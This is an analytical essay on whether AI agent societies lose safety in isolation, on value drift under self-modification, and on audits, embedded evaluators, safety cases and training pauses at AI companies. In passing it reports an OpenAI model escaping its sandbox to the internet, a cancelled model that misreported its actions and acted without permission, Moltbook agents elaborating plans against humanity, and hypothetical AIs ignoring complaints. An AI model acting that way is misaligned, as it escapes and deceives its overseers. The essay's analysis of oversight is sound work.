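*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the Moltbook network as a warning about agents that learn only from each other. One agent invented a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced they had joined and began writing doctrine. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan, and later participants neither objected nor reported it. Another agent proposed replacing English with a language built from 256 logical symbols, and others offered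 improvements.

These cases are weak evidence that the agents' values had decayed, because Wang and colleagues picked them out individually and did not test how the same agents would have responded before they joined. Agents that play along with a lobster religion may be treating it as a game. In a case the researchers class as a "collusion attack", one agent posted what looked like a secret access key. Others joked about it, but they also sensibly warned against using the key and recommended replacing it. Another agent kept posting the same compliment about "insightful architecture" under a call to overthrow humanity. It may have been a simple spam program from the start.

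Li and colleagues studied the whole network and found little sign that its agents influenced one another. The average content of each day's posts soon stabilized, but individual posts stayed varied and new phrases kept replacing old ones. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged. The direction of an agent's posts seemed to come from its underlying model or initial prompt.

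If that is right, the agents had hardly taught each other anything, including bad norms. The finding dates from February 2026, when Moltbook was still new, but it counts against the simplest version of the proposal. A system can take part in a society for weeks without learning its norms if nothing in the system's design turns other agents' reactions into lasting changes.

### Does safety decay without people?

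Wang and colleagues also have a theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on Moltbook. They claim that no society of agents can keep evolving, remain completely isolated from people and stay as safe as it was at the start. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Let π* be the ideal distribution of outputs by human standards of safety. The first agents carry some information about π* from their original training.
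2. In isolation, each generation learns only from outputs of the one before. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot hold more information about π* than its predecessor did.
3. Each generation learns from a limited number of outputs, N. If a certain safe behaviour has probability q, all N outputs will miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ.
4. Training does nothing directly to preserve a behaviour that is missing from the data, so it becomes rarer and the next generation is more likely to miss it.

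Suppose one in 1,000 of an assistant's outputs tells somebody with a smoking heater to unplug it. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no such advice. If the advice becomes half as common, the next sample of the same size has a 61% chance of containing none.

The argument identifies a real danger, but it does not prove that decay is inevitable. The theorem in step 2 allows the amount of information to stay the same. Step 4 relies on an assumption about how training affects behaviours missing from the data, and the formal result is only that isolated systems "typically" become less safe. A system could also keep everything it knew about human values but stop acting on it. An isolated society might protect itself by keeping an unchanged copy of the original model to screen each generation's training data. Wang and colleagues include a similar check in one of their proposed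 remedies, which regularly compares the agents with their original model and partly resets them if they have drifted too far.

The researchers also ran 20 rounds of learning with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In one system, a questioner agent wrote problems for a solver agent, and both learned from the results. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Agents in both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and did worse on a test of truthfulness. In the first system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

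An initial score of 3.6 means the attack already worked well on the agents before they had learned anything. More importantly, Wang and colleagues report no comparison with agents that kept receiving human feedback, so the tests can't show that isolation caused the decline. Single agents can also become less safe when they learn from tasks that people set. The paper suggests that human review of the training data might prevent the decline, but it doesn't test that either.

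### Which society should do the teaching?

To learn human norms, an AI needs a society in which people's reactions change what it does. Leibo and colleagues warn that norms in a society of machines could diverge from human values. Machines might sanction each other by cutting off data, computing power or network access for reasons unrelated to human welfare. Norms could diverge even if the machines are not sealed off from people, because as AI systems write more of the internet, later models will learn more of their moral common sense from earlier ones.

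What an AI learns also depends on who teaches it. An AI brought up only among slaveholders would learn that slavery was acceptable, so its teachers need to include the people a norm hurts. Letting everyone teach makes it easier for a coordinated group to mislead the AI, as Tay's users did. And because correcting a shared AI takes effort and benefits the whole community, each person has a reason to leave it to others.

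The AI may also change the people it learns from. Chatbots already express disapproval when they refuse a request or lecture a user, and a companion chatbot that answers a user's racist jokes with its own may make such jokes seem normal. If enough people adjust their behaviour to suit their AI systems, a system that learns from those people will partly be learning from its own influence on them.

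### How self-modification could undo the lesson

Goertzel expected even a well-raised AI to end up with values very different from those it learned. He imagined it improving itself cautiously, studying each change in advance and reversing obvious mistakes. Each version might still be acceptable to the one before it but outrageous to a much earlier one. For example, if every version disagrees with its predecessor on 1% of moral questions, and no version returns to an earlier view, the hundredth will agree with the original on only about 37% of them.

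This did not worry him, because human values have also changed radically. In his "Value Evolution Thesis", he predicted that such an AI would develop roughly the same range of values as people who upgraded their own brains with equal care, as long as both considered the physical material of a mind unimportant. He admitted that his two theses were vague and "only very weakly justified". Even if he is right, people who live through the change may find little comfort in that. Human societies took centuries to change their values, which gave people time to object, whereas an AI might go through a hundred versions in a few months.

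Comparing each version with the original instead of its predecessor would catch the drift. If people required 90% agreement, they would stop the AI at the eleventh change. But the same rule would stop an AI brought up among slaveholders from turning against slavery. People could instead judge each new version themselves and allow changes they considered improvements, but the AI could then improve only as fast as they could judge.

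Self-modification could also damage the AI's ability to learn norms. The AI might delete its records of other people's disapproval to save memory, or start ignoring complaints because it finishes more tasks that way. A test of its present behaviour would miss this damage if it still followed every norm it had already learned. People would be more likely to notice if they occasionally introduced a harmless new norm, such as avoiding a particular nickname, and checked whether the AI picked it up from their reactions.

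## Institutions around the companies that automate AI research

The company that built an AI employs the people best placed to test whether that AI can still learn a norm. The company also decides what to train next, which models may help with research, what to release and when to stop. Until an AI can improve itself without the company's help, the social setting around its developers probably matters most.

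In some ways, companies are easier to deter than the systems they build, because they can't copy themselves overnight and their employees can report them. But fines may do little to deter misconduct that happens months before a model goes on sale, because outsiders may not notice it.

### Audits required by law

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. California and New York already had AI safety laws, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

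Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the audits begin in January 2028 and apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

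The law's fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The larger fine is less than 0.004% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If skipping a required step let a company release a model a week earlier and earn an extra $20 million, even the certainty of a $3 million fine would not deter it. The law may work better through embarrassment, since the state can publish a list of the developers that comply.

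A laboratory with billions from investors but few sales would escape the audit. A company could also pass easily by writing an undemanding framework and following it fully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. This makes him worry that companies may submit one document to the state and use another for real decisions.

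### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit would come too late to stop a dangerous training run that lasts a few weeks, but someone working inside the company might notice the danger in time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

Six METR employees had started work at Anthropic by 15 October. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company may redact information such as customer data and some details of how its models work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own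 shares in the company or depend on it financially.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of practice.

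A small team of evaluators can find a repeated bad practice in a company's records much more reliably than it can find a single reckless decision. If the team has time to read a random 10% of the records and a bad practice shows up in 20 of them, it has an 88% chance of reading at least one of those 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the only sign of trouble is in a single record, the chance is 10%.

Evaluators can embarrass a company, but they can't fine it or stop a training run. Redactions can also weaken what evaluators publish, as happened with METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Thezvi thinks the companies have so far given less access than they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. A company can also avoid evaluation altogether by never inviting evaluators.

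### Making the case before training

A safety case requires the developer to argue that a system's danger is acceptably low, whereas audits and evaluations rely on outsiders to look for danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it. Covering development matters for self-improvement because a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has used that model.

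A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company, and support the claim like this:

1. The model cannot reach the internet. As evidence, other capable models have tried to get out of the same environment and failed.
2. If it does get out, a monitor will notice within minutes. As evidence, the monitor caught nearly all the misbehaviour that engineers staged to test it.
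3. Once the monitor raises an alarm, staff can stop the run before the model does serious damage. As evidence, they have practised doing so.

A critic can challenge any of these steps. For example, the models used to test the environment may have been weaker than the one being trained.

OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026. The company described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company uses or releases a finished model.

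According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also trained its frontier models without live internet access and had its strongest models try to break out. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine the decisions. All of this happens within OpenAI, so the company both argues that a model is safe and decides whether the argument is convincing.

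A safety case can go out of date, because an argument that one model is safe does not cover its successor, or even the same model after it has collected notes on its past successes.

### European fines and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. A company that provides general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose these fines. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 200 times the maximum in Illinois. Unlike a fixed maximum, the percentage cap also rises as a company's turnover grows.

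The Act does less to regulate models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the European and Californian laws, covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers models used internally only in some cases, where the risk is that they might get around oversight. A company could therefore use a model to speed up its research for months with less scrutiny than a chatbot on sale would receive.

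President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

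| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | Penalty | Who can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Whether a company follows its own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less |
| Embedded evaluators | Most of what staff know about risk, less redactions | Bad publicity | Companies that do not invite them |
| Safety cases | What the company chooses to publish | Delay, if the company finds its own case weak | Companies that accept their own weak arguments |
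| EU AI Act | What the law makes companies disclose | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Companies that stay out of the European market and, in part, those that keep a model in-house |
| White House accord | What the company's auditor reports | None | Anyone |

### How competition weakens promises

Several AI companies once promised more than any of these arrangements requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies set conditions under which a company would halt development if its safeguards were inadequate.

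Anthropic had promised to pause development of dangerous models, but it dropped the commitment when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that it did so to avoid slowing development. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while a close rival carries on, the less careful company builds the dangerous model anyway. But a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead is easy to keep, and it doesn't apply when rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

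OpenAI had written a similar exception into its policy in April 2025. It allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). If every company had a clause like this, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

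When Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will now wait 14 days before using the model to improve future ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals.

To see what the wait might achieve, suppose the next model needs 120 days of work at the present pace, and that work continues at this pace during the wait. The table shows how many days the next model would take:

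| Waiting period | If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | If it makes research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 12 |
| 14 days | 85 | 25 |
| 90 days | 110 | 93 |

With a modest speed-up, the 14-day wait delays the next model by less than five days. With a sudden acceleration, it raises the time to the next model from 12 days to 25, but the company would still be developing models almost five times as fast as before. Only the longer wait would keep the company close to its present pace.

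Amodei thinks competition can also strengthen promises, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practices. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But admitting six evaluators demands much less of a company than halting a training run, so this kind of competition may spread the easier safeguards and leave the more demanding ones to somebody else. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

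### The pauses of 2026

Both companies still slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of them got around its security and reached the internet without permission. It then cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further, so the cancellation did not end the research behind it.

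By Amodei's account, Anthropic began its delay without any such incident. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and make its parameters harder to steal.

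UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued during the delay, which would make up some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". He said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, it would lose almost half of that lead by pausing for six weeks. The pause is better evidence of restraint than a written policy, because the company gave up six weeks of pretraining. However, Anthropic will also decide for itself in January whether the new model meets its standards.

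### Agreeing on a pace

A company that pauses alone does not know whether its rivals are taking similar care, and OpenAI cited this problem when it asked for common standards. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had already proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

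In his November essay, Amodei wanted a federal law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI development more generally. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, which would close the gap in laws that apply mainly to released models. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. States could still pass stricter laws.

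Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first limit, this would mean showing that people can reliably monitor what the model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

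Limits of this kind need a measure of capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better.

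Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose one model treats "rainfall" as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/4. Another splits it into "rain" and "fall" and gives each a probability of 1/2, so the whole word also gets 1/4. The two models predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has 2.

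OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least agree on a measure.

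### Objections to slowing down

Amodei rejects a full pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay large benefits in medicine and elsewhere. He believes American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so he would combine a slower pace with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Thezvi thinks the American lead is more secure than that. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country joined, because the objection about authoritarian states would not apply to it.

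Elon Musk backed Amodei's call but doubted that research itself would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his suggestion that companies might instead hold back new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse by customers but do little about self-improvement, because an unreleased model can still work on its successor. It might even make matters worse, because only the owners of the most capable systems could examine them.

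Others question the companies' motives. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to coverage of accusations that the leading companies are slowing AI progress, with a headline about whether their aim is safety or market control. The suspicion is reasonable, since leading firms gain if an agreed pace stops smaller ones from catching up. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product also looks like the collusion that competition law forbids. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A law with outside enforcement would partly answer this objection, because the companies would not set the terms in private.

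### Building institutions before they are needed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that society should build institutions before AI can replace human researchers. The argument runs as follows:

1. The amount of thinking that people devote to research grows by less than 5% a year.
2. The amount that AI could contribute is growing at least 25-fold a year.
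3. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort will therefore rise very quickly, and may produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.
4. People and their institutions will not speed up nearly as much, so they will have to make more decisions with less time for each.

The figures imply that a government waiting for clear evidence could act too late, because the year before AI effort catches up with human effort looks fairly ordinary. Suppose human effort is worth 1 unit and grows by 4% a year, while AI effort grows 25-fold a year and reaches 1 unit today. A year ago AI contributed only 0.04, so total effort was about 1 unit. Today it is 2, and in a year it will be about 26.

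Forethought illustrates the effect on decisions by imagining the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

Forethought accepts that very capable AI advisers would help design these institutions, but thinks some problems will arrive before trustworthy advisers do. Some solutions are also possible only in advance. For example, rivals might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. Forethought therefore recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for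 governments to use AI.

The forecast assumes that research mainly requires thinking. Forethought itself expects slower progress in fields that depend on long or costly experiments. Training a model also takes time and computing power, so AI research may hit similar limits. But institutions can fall behind well before progress becomes ten times as fast.

### Could institutions act fast enough?

Illinois allowed about 18 months between passing its law and requiring the first audits. If AI progresses 1.9 times as fast as it used to, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring almost three years of progress at the old pace. If it progresses ten times as fast, they would bring 15 years' worth, and a company that took the full 72 hours to report an incident would make a month's worth of progress before the state heard about it.

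Rules can avoid this problem if they depend on events instead of dates. Amodei proposes a risk assessment before each training run, so a company that trained models twice as often would be assessed twice as often. If the law also barred the company from starting a run until an outside regulator approved it, a slow regulator would delay the run instead of falling behind.

As AI sped up research, waiting for reviews would take up a larger share of a company's time. Suppose each review takes 30 days. If a company needs 120 days to build a model, reviews take up a fifth of its time. If AI cuts the building time to 12 days, reviews take up 71%. The company, its investors and perhaps its government would press for quicker approval, especially if a foreign rival did not have to wait. The regulator could use AI to review faster, but it would then have to trust its AI reviewers, which may come from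 the companies it regulates.

None of the five arrangements in place or being set up at the end of 2026 requires a company to get an outsider's permission before training a model. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits begin. Anthropic could start its delayed training run that month if it is satisfied with its own progress.
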